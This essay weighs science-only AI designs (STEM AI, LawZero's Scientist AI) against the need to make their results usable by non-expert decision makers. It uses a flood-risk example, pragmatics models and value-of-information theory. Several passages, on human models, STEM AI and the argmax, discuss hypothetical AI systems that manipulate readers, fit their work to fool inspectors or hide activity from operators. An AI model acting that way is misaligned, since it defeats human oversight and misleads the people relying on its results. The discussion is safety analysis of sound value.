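# Making machine-generated scientific results usable by non-expert decision makers

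## Science-only AI and the question of who reads its results

A science-only AI is an artificial intelligence that its developers train and use only on science, engineering or mathematics. It might work on proteins, alloys, river flows or theorems. Its developers deliberately keep it from forming a human model, meaning information about what people believe, want, approve of or are likely to do. Some existing narrow programs, such as those that predict how a protein folds, roughly fit this description. The proposal to build a far more capable version comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Unlike a science-only AI, today's leading systems learn a lot about people, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing and then reward the answers that users approve of.

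Suppose engineers give a science-only AI the rainfall records, soil samples and river measurements for a valley with a town in it, and ask how often the river will overtop the embankment above the town. The embankment's designers assumed a 1 in 200 chance in any year, but the AI's analysis puts the chance at about 1 in 40. The raw result, meaning the output before anyone selects from it, shortens it, plots it or explains it, is a large file of probability distributions over peak water levels, one for each stretch of embankment, with the simulations and fitted parameters behind them. The minister who can pay for a higher embankment trained as a lawyer. She has twenty minutes for the subject and lacks the expertise to check the file.

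The minister is a non-expert decision maker, someone who has the authority to act on a result but could not check it from the technical record. Judges, chief executives and board members of regulators often are too. "Non-expert" describes a person's relation to one result, not their general education. A hydrologist on the board of a drug regulator is a non-expert when the result concerns liver enzymes.

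### Why leave people out of the machine

The main reason for restricting an AI to science concerns how people check its work. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant start from the gap between what people would want on reflection and the procedures they use to judge what they get, such as approving a plan after a limited look at it. An AI that models those procedures can produce work that passes inspection without being good.

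One example is a machine that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first test it in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, on data from a made-up city, and then on stranger made-up data. Each time, the designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Whether the operators should now trust it with the real city depends partly on whether the AI has information about human approval. If it has none, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. But if the AI models approval, some of the effort that went into the design may have gone into pleasing the operators, so their satisfaction is weaker evidence that the design is good.

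In the second case, the operators lose an independent audit, a check by people whose judgement the AI could not have been fitted to because it had no information about it. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this loss in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They argue that human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the judgement used to audit them. They compare this to a student revising from past exam papers, which raises the student's mark but makes it a poorer guide to whether the student knows the subject.

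Leaving people out does not make the audit perfectly independent. Each time the inspectors reject an odd design and the engineers debug the system, the surviving version is slightly more likely to have flaws the inspectors cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but think this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system, not within the system's own search for a design.

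The other major reason to build science-only AI is that software has bugs. A coding error in a flood model produces a wrong water level, but in a system that models ministers too, the same error could also produce reassurances that ministers would find persuasive. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small departure from the intended design could turn modelling into manipulation. A good psychological model of the people in charge also makes it easier for a system to hide its activity from operators and hack into systems they believe to be secure. Finally, a system that encodes and cares about human values gives hostile outsiders something to threaten.

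They add two more speculative worries. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict goal-seeking creatures might develop goal-seeking parts, though they think this second risk rises only slightly.

They admit, however, that it is hard to see how to put a system without human models to good use. Even if it had solved theorem proving, or manufacturing at the scale of single atoms, it is unclear how anyone would use that to create a better future. Somebody would have to turn the things people want into tasks that make no reference to people, either unaided or with systems that are equally ignorant of people. Even then, the tasks would reveal some information about people. A transit system is for passengers, a choice of puzzles reflects whoever chose them, and the engineers in the valley asked about that embankment because people live below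 it.

Kumar and Garrabrant were thinking mostly about how to specify a task. The minister faces a different form of the same difficulty when she receives the result. The task may have been perfectly well specified and the answer correct, but she still has a file she cannot read. Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their reasons as decisive, and Garrabrant debated the matter with another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, in 2021. They advised developers to decide early whether to model humans very well or not at all.

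### STEM AI

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared this idea, under the name "STEM AI", with other proposals. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a trained model, to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything beyond its sandbox. The appeal, as Kumar and Garrabrant had described, is that such a model would be much less able to trick its operators.

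Hubinger thinks an AI needs more than ignorance of people to be safe. He expects that the best STEM AIs, at the limit of performance, would still develop goals that put them at odds with humans, and that a model that considers only its sandbox could create another that considers the outside world. He suggests either preventing the model from running any optimization process of its own or ensuring that any such process ignores the later effects of its outputs. Both might be easier to enforce in an AI that has no models of humans.

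Hubinger thinks STEM AI could solve purely technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology, which could bring larger economic gains than any other kind of advanced AI, as well as cures for major illnesses. Someone who wants advanced AI for those benefits might find it a perfectly acceptable substitute. But it is the only one of the eleven proposals he rules out altogether for helping to align later AI systems, meaning to make them pursue what people intend. Alignment requires thinking about humans, and STEM AI's safety depends on its never doing so. STEM AI might therefore produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without helping people learn how to make it safe. He mentions one possible remedy, using the system to develop technologies such as whole-brain emulation that might help with alignment indirectly, but calls its prospects quite unclear.

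Hubinger counts the gains on his list as soon as the machine can solve the problem. But a drug reaches patients only after a regulator has approved it and a health service has agreed to pay for it, and he does not discuss those steps. He comes closer when he describes microscope AI, a related proposal in which researchers inspect a trained predictor to learn what it has picked up about its data, then use that knowledge to guide decisions. Where the decisions are few and large, he thinks keeping a human in the loop is little burden, and improving that human's understanding may be enough. The embankment decision is of this kind. But the human he has in mind works with transparency tools, or at least learns from people who do, whereas the minister has only twenty minutes.

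### Scientist AI, which does model people

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Scientist AI" as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. Despite its name, it is not another science-only design. Its world model generates causal theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to assign a probability to any answer to any question. Bengio and colleagues call the system "non-agentic", meaning roughly that it would favour no outcome over another and would have almost no freedom to choose its outputs.

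Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build science-only AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* puts its initial philanthropic funding at $40 million and its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million.

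The plan does not exclude knowledge of people from the system. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training the system to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. They also warned that someone could misuse the system to tailor propaganda or model how voters behave, which would require it to contain a good deal of information about voters. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the system's intended scope as everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior".

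*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the latest full account of the design, explains how the system would learn from human writing without copying it. Before training, a step called contextualization turns most ordinary text into a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. The system separately estimates whether the claim is true. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet full of pages declaring that the Earth is flat. Their system would use those pages to get better at modelling flat-Earthers, rather than absorbing the claim as an ordinary language model would.

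Since ignorance cannot make the system safe, LawZero relies on the training process. No training signal may depend on what happens in the world after the system gives an answer, so training does not directly reward a version that steers its users. Bengio and colleagues use this restriction and some further assumptions to show that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training has had its effect, and *C* is the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that both are small. The bound concerns hidden goals inside the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes among the things the bound does not cover.

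So Kumar and Garrabrant would remove the information a machine could use to fool its inspectors, whereas LawZero leaves the information in and tries to remove any motive for using it that way. LawZero's design even relies on forecasts about people. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software checks how much the release would raise the probability of harm. In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, which depends on what the user would do, and the software withholds the figure.

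If someone in the valley asked whether the minister will take "1 in 40" to mean that the next flood is forty years away, a science-only AI would have no information to base an answer on. A working Scientist AI could estimate the probability, but the minister's staff might never see it, since Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about the behaviour of agents. Having information about readers is also different from being able to explain things to them. Bengio and colleagues want explanations to be summaries that a human or another AI can question further, but the later rule about training signals would seem to forbid rewarding the predictor for answers that readers turned out to understand.

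The system may also become agentic. LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research. Podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio believes the same predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be that solid in practice or arrive in time to matter.

### The argument from the reader

The objection to a science-only AI that the minister's case suggests has four premises.

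1. An institution acts on a result only when someone with authority grasps what the finding is, how certain it is and what depends on it.
2. Raw results do not give that person this grasp.
3. Selecting, summarizing, drawing and explaining results well all require information about the audience.
4. That information must come from the AI or from somewhere else.

The first premise requires the minister to know that overtopping is about five times as likely as the designers assumed, how far off that estimate could be, and that she must choose between paying for a higher embankment now and leaving the town exposed while someone takes more measurements. She does not need to understand hydrology. Anyone who thinks that institutions regularly act on findings that nobody in charge has grasped will reject this premise.

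Everything in the file may be correct, but by the second premise it does not get her that far. A shorter file would not obviously help. If the AI printed only the number 0.025, she would in a sense have the finding, but she would not know how far to trust it or what to do about it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that presenting results well to a decision maker always requires some information about the intended readers. Someone has to pick the one stretch of embankment in the file that matters, decide which caveats the minister can do without, and choose whether to show her a curve of water levels or a map of flooded streets. A 1 in 40 chance of flooding each year is also, if the years are independent, a 47% chance of at least one flood in twenty-five years, and nobody can tell from the river data which figure she is more likely to read correctly. Any information about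 the readers that shapes these choices is an audience model, wherever it is kept. It may be as simple as a rule about page length or as detailed as the knowledge gained from long acquaintance with one minister.

The fourth premise is close to a truism, but it is interesting for what "somewhere else" could include. The information could come from the minister's civil servants, from a fixed reporting format that people designed years earlier for ministers, or from a second AI system that models readers and does no science. Whichever one turns the raw result into something the minister can use is the translator.

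Two conclusions are easy to confuse. The weak conclusion, which follows from the four premises, is that judgement about human readers has to enter somewhere between the raw result and the decision. The strong conclusion is that the AI itself must model people, which requires a fifth premise, that no outside source can supply that judgement well enough. A defender of the strong conclusion might argue that civil servants cannot tell which caveats matter in a result they do not understand, that findings will arrive faster than any staff can translate them, or that a fixed format will fail on the first finding of a kind its designers did not imagine.

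If that fifth premise is false, the argument supports only the weak conclusion. A science-only AI then remains possible, but the institution has to pay for translators, and the engineers who audit the flood model keep the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted for them. If the premise is true and the strong conclusion holds, the machine's builders have to choose between making it useful to ministers and leaving out any model of them. The second AI system does not fit neatly into either case. It would leave the scientific machine without a model of humans, which is all that the weak conclusion requires, but it would also reintroduce such a model at the point where the minister reads the results.

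## What it means to be legible and to model an audience

Legibility depends on the reader and the purpose. A result is legible when its presentation lets a given reader use it correctly for a given purpose. The minister cannot use the flood file, but a hydrologist could open it and soon find which stretch of embankment the river would overtop first. The hydrologist would get little from the sentence "the chance of a flood is about 1 in 40 a year, five times what the designers assumed", which is most of what the minister needs. But if the river were already rising and the minister had to decide whether to evacuate the town tonight, an annual probability would not help her.

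The word "correctly" rules out presentations that only seem clear. A minister may find a sentence containing "1 in 40" easy to read but think it means the next flood is forty years away. That sentence is not legible to her for deciding when to build. Requiring a correct reading also makes legibility testable. Testers can show a presentation to readers like the minister, ask what they would do, and compare the answers with what the same readers would choose after an expert had taken them through the whole file.

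Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, uses "legible" in much the same way. Carter, a computational biologist, fears that AI systems will produce discoveries in concepts that people do not share, and that nobody will be able to use those discoveries. He wants findings to stay legible to laboratories, clinics and regulators, and he treats legibility as a matter of degree. He distinguishes it from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Engineers could trace every computation in the flood model and still have no explanation that the minister could use.

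### Accessible, checkable, understood, ready to act on

People easily confuse legibility with four other properties, and a result can have one of these without the others. Suppose the ministry posts the flood estimate on a public website, but a power company owns the river measurements behind it and will not release them. Everyone can then access the estimate, but nobody outside the company can check it.

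People can also check a result without understanding it. If a machine splits a 300-digit number into two factors, anyone with a computer can multiply them together and confirm the answer without knowing how the machine found them. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate.

A decision maker can understand a result and still lack the information needed to act on it. An adviser might explain to the minister that gravel has built up on the river bed since engineers designed the embankment, so the same flow of water now reaches a higher level. The minister could then explain the problem to parliament herself. But she still cannot choose between dredging and a higher embankment if nobody has told her what each would cost and how far it would lower the risk.

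People also act on things they do not understand, so these are not steps that must happen in order. Carter's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than seventy years, although scientists still do not fully know how it works. Doctors know from long experience and clinical trials what it does for patients. The evidence on metformin is therefore legible to a doctor who wants to prescribe it, but much less so to a chemist who wants to design a better drug. Legibility does not guarantee action either, since the minister may find a summary perfectly legible but have no money left in her budget.

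### How much the presenter knows about the reader

An audience model can contain almost nothing or a great deal. The table lists five levels of detail and the form the flood result might take at each.

| Degree | What shapes the presentation | The flood result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about readers | The file exactly as the program writes it |
| Fixed convention | A format that people agreed in advance | One annual probability, in the usual box on the ministry's form |
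| Decision problem | The reader's options and what is at stake in each | "Raise the embankment", worked out from costs and losses that officials supplied |
| Interpretation | What readers know and how they will take the words | "A 47% chance in twenty-five years", because earlier ministers misread "1 in 40" |
| Reaction | What readers will feel, approve of or do | A photograph of the primary school, because this minister pays for projects that protect children |

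A decision problem is a list of possible actions, possible states of the world, and the gain or loss from each action in each state. It describes the minister's situation but not how she thinks.

Familiar objects do not always fit into one row. The height of the liquid in a thermometer depends on the temperature, not on who is looking at it. The marks on the glass follow a convention, Celsius or Fahrenheit. A clinical thermometer also covers only a narrow range because its makers knew that nurses would use it on living patients, though the liquid works just as well without that information.

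A phone directory is sorted by surname, so it serves anyone who has a surname and wants a number, but it is almost useless to someone who has a number and wants the surname. A convention like this can work without a model of individual readers because someone decided long ago what they would want to look up.

A weather forecast can use any of the last four degrees. "30% chance of rain" follows a convention. A frost warning depends on a decision problem if it goes out to fruit growers whenever the risk is high enough to make covering the trees worthwhile. A forecaster who avoids the word "likely" because viewers disagree about what it means is modelling interpretation. One who exaggerates a storm so that people will leave the coast is modelling their reactions.

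Textbooks depend mostly on interpretation. The author has to know what students have already learned and which mistakes they tend to make. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) proposes software that would keep updating a model of its readers as they ask questions.

Advertisements usually aim at a reaction, though a card in a shop window offering a bicycle for £50 does little more than follow a convention. An advertiser can also aim at a reaction without understanding it. If a company tries twenty slogans and keeps whichever sells the most soap, the sales figures have shaped the message, and nobody at the company needs to know why it works. Documents of the same kind can therefore involve different degrees of audience modelling, depending on what information about readers went into choosing the message, including information that arrived only as success or failure.

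### Where the safety worries begin

Kumar and Garrabrant give, as one example of a human model, a program that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a description of an outcome. This program models reactions, and everyone who worries about human models worries about reaction models. But Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about psychological models also covers models of how people interpret what they read. Knowing that ministers misread "1 in 40" would help a system cause that misreading as much as it would help the system prevent it.

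A decision problem is harder to classify. A table of building costs and flood losses records something about what people want, so strictly speaking an AI that holds it has a small human model. But officials wrote the table, an inspector can read all of it, and it contains nothing about how anyone will respond to a sentence. A fixed convention contains even less information about people, though a reporting form still reflects something about its designers. Kumar and Garrabrant state the problem in terms of mutual information, which rises gradually, so their argument gives no natural threshold.

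A practical reason to set the threshold low anyway is that a low threshold would be easier to check. Someone inspecting the inside of an AI might be able to tell computation about rivers from computation about people. Telling honest computation about people from the manipulative kind would be much harder, since a good explanation and a good deception draw on many of the same facts. Someone more hopeful about inspection could reply that the task matters more than the threshold, because an AI that works on flood models will learn little about people even if people grade its answers, whereas one that sells things will learn a lot.

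Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on a website about AI alignment and other subjects, sets a higher threshold. It describes an AI that may model minds only in ways its developers have approved. They might let it model some of their intentions in more detail, but not in enough detail to manipulate them. This would permit some modelling of how people interpret its output. It would also require a reliable way to detect whenever the AI modelled a person or anything people had partly affected, such as the river in a farmed and embanked valley. A commenter below the entry doubts that the restriction would help much, arguing that if an AI behaves well only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and it will probably cause trouble anyway.

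A related entry, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, identifies a different source of danger. It lists as an open problem how an AI could explain things to programmers "without putting the programmers inside an argmax", meaning a search for the highest-scoring output. An explanation can score well by satisfying its readers without informing them. On this view, whether an AI selects its messages by their effect on readers matters more than how much it knows about those readers. The soap company's method would then be more worrying than the textbook author's, although the author knows far more about the audience. LawZero's design, which keeps information about people but never trains the predictor on the effects of its answers, fits this view better than it fits Kumar and Garrabrant's.

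### From Grice to a formula

Interpretation is the most sharply disputed degree, and a small mathematical model shows what it involves. The model builds on an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners assume speakers are cooperating with them and therefore following certain maxims. Speakers should say what they believe to be true (Quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner).

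Listeners can learn things that the speaker never said. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025) gives the example of a person who answers "Do you have siblings?" with "I have a brother". The answer would still be true if the person had two brothers and a sister, but the person would normally have mentioned the other siblings, so the listener concludes that the brother is the only one.

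In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) expressed this reasoning as probabilities. Their approach became known as the Rational Speech Act model. Suppose an AI has tested every clay sample from the embankment for strength, and at least one has failed. In one possible world all the samples failed, and in the other not all of them did. The AI can send one of two messages, "some samples failed" or "all samples failed". Before reading the message, the minister thinks both worlds are equally likely.

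The model starts with a literal reader, who goes only by what the words mean:

L0(w|m) ∝ truth(m,w) · P(w)

Here *w* is a world, *m* is a message, and P(w) is the prior, the probability the reader gave that world before seeing the message. The truth term is 1 if the message is true in that world and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is always to scale the numbers to add up to 1. "Some samples failed" is true in both worlds, since if all of them failed then some did, so the literal reader still gives "not all" a probability of 1/2. "All samples failed" is true in only one world, so she becomes certain of that world.

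Next comes a writer who knows the facts and prefers messages that would lead the literal reader to them:

S1(m|w) ∝ L0(w|m)^α

The number α sets how strongly the writer favours the better message, and here it is 1. If some but not all of the samples failed, only "some" is true, so the writer uses it with probability 1. If all of them failed, the literal reader would assign the truth a probability of 1/2 after reading "some" and 1 after reading "all". Scaled to sum to 1, these values give the writer a probability of 1/3 of using "some" and 2/3 of using "all".

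Finally, a pragmatic reader works backwards from the message to the facts that would have led such a writer to choose it:

L1(w|m) ∝ S1(m|w) · P(w)

For "some samples failed", the world in which not all failed gets 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, and the world in which all failed gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. These become 3/4 and 1/4 when scaled to add up to 1. The pragmatic reader is 75% sure that not all the samples failed, because a writer who knew they all had would probably have said so.

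The difference could change what the minister does. Suppose she will have the whole embankment rebuilt if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that every sample failed. The same true sentence would lead her to rebuild if she read it literally and put the chance at 50%, but not if she read it pragmatically and put it at 25%.

The best message also depends on the reader. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives a fuller rule for the writer, which scores a message by the logarithm of the reader's probability for the truth, minus a penalty for the words. Suppose that some samples failed and others did not. "Some but not all samples failed" would make either reader certain, so it scores 0 before the penalty. The shorter "some samples failed" scores about −0.69 with the literal reader and −0.29 with the pragmatic one,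 if both still interpret it as before. If the extra words carry a penalty of 0.5, the writer should use the longer sentence for the literal reader and the shorter one for the pragmatic reader.

Scontras and colleagues show that this rule combines truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The basic version has no separate term for relevance, so somebody must already have decided that the minister should hear about the strength of the clay.

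The writer's rule is also relevant to the dispute about safety. As α grows, the writer comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring message, which is the argmax that the Arbital entry warns about. This is harmless here because the score is the probability that the reader assigns to the truth. If a programmer replaced that score with the probability that the minister pays for the embankment, the same rule would select the most persuasive message, whether or not it was true.

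### How people actually read

The 3/4 depends on more than the words. With α = 4, the pragmatic reader's confidence that not all the samples failed rises to 17/18. Prior beliefs can push the other way. If the minister starts out 90% sure that the whole embankment is rotten, "some samples failed" leaves her, as a pragmatic reader, 75% sure that all of them did. (This keeps the literal reader's prior equal, as Frank and Goodman did according to the online textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*.)

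How readers interpret a claim also depends on what they think the writer has seen. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, told fifty people about Laura, whose three letters almost always contain cheques. Laura says how many letters she has looked at and that some of them have cheques inside. The participants then divided $100 between the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, that difference disappeared, at least among participants who accepted that she did not know the full answer. So if the minister is unsure whether the AI tested every sample, she cannot tell whether "some" was meant to suggest "not all".

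In Frank and Goodman's experiment, participants might see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". The model gives the blue square a higher probability, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". Its predictions correlated at 0.99 with bets on which object a word referred to, and at 0.98 with bets on which word a speaker would use.

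That result is weaker evidence for pragmatic reading than it looks. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the materials and found that pragmatic reasoning could settle the answer in only about 17% of the trials. In about a third, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, reasoning could not have helped. In three new experiments, a simple literal model that used word meanings and a measure of which objects stood out fitted people's interpretations as well as the full pragmatic model did. People chose informative words when speaking, but when listening they rarely took into account that the speaker would do the same. In a word-association game from *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (2018), a literal model beat every pragmatic version by a wide margin.

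Both studies used artificial games, and the one by Sikos and colleagues gave each participant a single turn with a stranger, which offers little reason to think hard about the other person. Mayn and colleagues found more pragmatic reading when they varied the supposed sender of an ambiguous message. Participants who believed it came from another adult were much more likely to read something extra into it than those who believed it came from a four-year-old, who more often took it literally. But people also varied a lot within each group. The 1/2 and the 3/4 can therefore both describe real ministers, and the same minister might move from one to the other depending on how clever she thinks the AI is.

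### Could a dictionary be enough?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the writer needs any psychology. The "reader" in the formula for S1 is only a list of which messages are true in which worlds, plus a prior. In Goodman and Stuhlmüller's version, the lexicon alone determines the literal reading. Mayn and colleagues note that some researchers regard the literal reader as a dummy component that starts the calculation, although experiments have found people who behave like literal readers. Scontras and colleagues say that the framework describes the problem speakers face, not how anyone processes language.

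According to this objection, good communication needs only shared conventions. An AI with a dictionary and the writer's rule would tend to choose "all samples failed" when all of them had, even if it had no information about ministers. People could supply the dictionary in advance, and a science-only AI could use it without learning how any particular reader thinks.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) gives the sceptic some support. In its simulation, an artificial listener learned to pick out one image from three and was then tested on sets of five, with speakers who expected either a literal or a pragmatic listener. With the speaker who expected a literal listener, whose messages were slightly longer, the listener picked the right image about 85.5% of the time, whether or not it used pragmatic reasoning. With the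 more concise speaker, it was right 80.5% of the time without pragmatic reasoning and 81.2% with it. Explicit messages helped both kinds of listener because the listener had learned the words imperfectly, although Naszádi and colleagues had expected matched pairs to do best.

A writer who does not know the reader can often just be explicit. A rule that every laboratory report must give the number of samples tested and the number that failed would remove the ambiguity of "some". "12 tested, 3 failed" means the same to a literal reader, a pragmatic reader and a reader who suspects that the AI looked at only half the clay. Because the rule is a fixed convention, the AI can follow it without modeling how readers interpret its reports.

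Being explicit takes up space, though. The messages in the simulation were one or two words long, while the flood file has thousands of facts that someone could spell out, and the minister has twenty minutes. The formula also needs a prior. Frank and Goodman found no way to calculate which objects would stand out to people, so they asked people. For the minister, the prior is what she already expects to hear, which can't be looked up in a dictionary.

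Conventions are also less fixed than the objection requires. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners changed how they understood "might" and "probably" after brief exposure to a particular speaker. Conventions also differ between professions. The engineer says a sample has "failed" if it falls below the design strength, even if it would hold for another century, while the minister may picture it crumbling.

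The sceptic's strongest objection is that the formula cannot be used until someone has listed the possible worlds and the possible messages. In the experiments, the researchers did this with a handful of shapes and words. Scontras and colleagues concede that modellers choose the alternative messages largely ad hoc. For strength tests on clay, engineers and officials can agree on the list once and use it for decades. But suppose the AI finds that the embankment is strong enough and that the danger comes from a disused drain underneath it, which nobody thought to list. Someone then has to work out, without help from a dictionary, that the minister will take "the embankment passed" to mean "the town is safe".

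## Choosing which results to release

Someone has to decide whether to tell the minister about the disused drain before anyone chooses how to describe it. The AI's analysis of the valley contains thousands of findings about clay, gravel, rainfall, pumps and wells, and she has time for perhaps five. If the AI could rank its findings by importance without knowing who will use them, this step at least would need no audience model.

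### What a result is worth

One way to rank findings is by how much information they carry, measured in bits. A result that settles a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit. Suppose result A settles whether one ancient flood or two laid down a bed of gravel deep under a valley, and both answers had been equally likely. Result A carries one bit, but nobody will do anything differently because of it.

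Result B concerns a second town, downstream, where engineers put the chance of a serious flood at 10%. A new analysis has a 75% chance of lowering that figure to 4% and a 25% chance of raising it to 28%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new figures average 10%, as they must if the engineers' first estimate was sensible. B carries only about 0.07 bits of information, because people in the town will still be unsure whether it will flood.

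Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, proposed a different measure in *Information Value Theory* (1966). A result is worth the expected cost of a person's best choice without it, minus the expected cost of their best choice with it. Suppose a flood would cost the town £100 million, and defences that prevent it cost £20 million. Without B, the town does nothing, because the expected cost of £10 million is less than the cost of building. With B, the town still does nothing if the chance of a flood falls to 4%, at an expected cost of £4 million. If the chance rises to 28%, the town builds, since £20 million is less than the expected flood cost of £28 million. The expected cost with B is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = £8 million, so B is worth £2 million. A is worth nothing, although it contains about fourteen times as much information.

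If the defences cost 50 instead, the town would not build them even at 28%, so B would also be worth nothing, although the river is the same. An AI that had studied only the river would not know what the defences cost, so it could not tell whether B was worth anything to the town.

Perhaps bits are just a poor measure, and a better one would rank results for everybody. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a ranking exists, most fully in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever their options, stakes and prior beliefs, if and only if the second source is a garbled version of the first. Garbling means that someone could produce the second report from the first by adding noise, without looking at the world again:

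P₂(y|w) = Σₓ g(y|x) · P₁(x|w)

Here *w* is the true state of the world, *x* is the first source's report and *y* is the second's. The noise *g* depends on *x* but not on *w*.

Suppose a clerk writes down result B over a bad telephone line and mixes up "high" and "low" one time in ten. A report of "high" now means a 22% chance of flooding instead of 28%, and the clerk's version is worth 0.6 to the first town instead of 2. No town would do better with the clerk's version than with the original.

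Another result, C, has a 40% chance of ruling out a flood and a 60% chance of raising its probability to one in six. C carries about 0.08 bits, roughly the same as B. The table shows the value of B and C to towns that would all lose 100 in a flood but face different building costs.

| Cost of defences | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

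The town with cheap defences would build them unless it could be sure there was no danger, so only C can save it money. The town that would pay 20 for defences would build them only if it learned that the danger was above 20%, which it can learn only from B. Since each result is more useful than the other to some town, neither is a garbled version of the other (one made by adding noise), and by Blackwell's theorem no ranking of the two holds for all towns. Most pairs of real results are much less related than B and C. For example, a finding about liver enzymes can't be produced by adding noise to a finding about clay.

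Even without information about its users, an AI can drop duplicates, rounded versions of more precise results, and early runs that a later run on the same data made obsolete. This might remove much of the flood file, but thousands of findings would remain, and the AI would have no basis for ranking them.

To go further, the AI needs a decision problem. Officials can write down the costs and losses, and the AI can calculate the rest. This works even for some findings that officials didn't anticipate. Nobody listed the drain, but the officials did list "the town floods", and the AI can calculate that the drain makes a flood more likely and that knowing about it would change what the minister should build. The method fails when a finding has consequences the officials didn't list. If the soil samples also show arsenic near the town's wells, a table that covers only floods gives that finding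 a value of zero.

### Releasing everything

Blackwell's theorem also suggests that the AI's operators could avoid choosing by publishing everything and letting readers find what they need. A rational decision maker can always ignore free information, so it never makes her worse off on average. The theorem implies this because having no information is the most garbled version of any source.

The best evidence for this policy is the AlphaFold database. AlphaFold, from the company DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of more than 350,000 predicted structures, and a year later they expanded it to more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein that scientists had catalogued. They released the structures without picking out the important ones, and gave each position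 in every protein a confidence score from 0 to 100 so users could see which parts of a structure to distrust. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool et al., 2021) reports that 58% of the positions in human proteins had a confident prediction, including 36% that had a very confident one.

Google DeepMind said in November 2025 that more than three million researchers in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold. Biologists chose which results to look at themselves, mostly by searching for a protein they already worked on. Other scientists later grouped the structures by shape into about 2.3 million clusters, which required no information about readers. But most of AlphaFold's success came from experts who arrived with a query, whereas the minister would not have known to search the flood file for a drain.

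GNoME, another DeepMind system, predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) reported 2.2 million candidate structures and released about 380,000 that they considered the most stable. They said that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Stability is a good criterion for choosing results without knowing who will use them, since it depends only on energies, but a stable crystal may be of no use to anyone.

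In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of DeepMind's list and reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would want. They thought the entries should be called proposed compounds, because chemists usually reserve the word "material" for something with a use. They also called for more expertise in synthesis and crystallography. DeepMind had done some sorting by use itself, drawing on the knowledge that people want better batteries to pick out 528 possible lithium conductors that might improve them.

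Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism does not show that publishing the list was a mistake, since a battery company can filter out the entries it doesn't need with little effort. But the number of entries was a poor guide to how much usable chemistry the list contained, and a minister who read about hundreds of thousands of new materials would not have known that without the two chemists' criticism.

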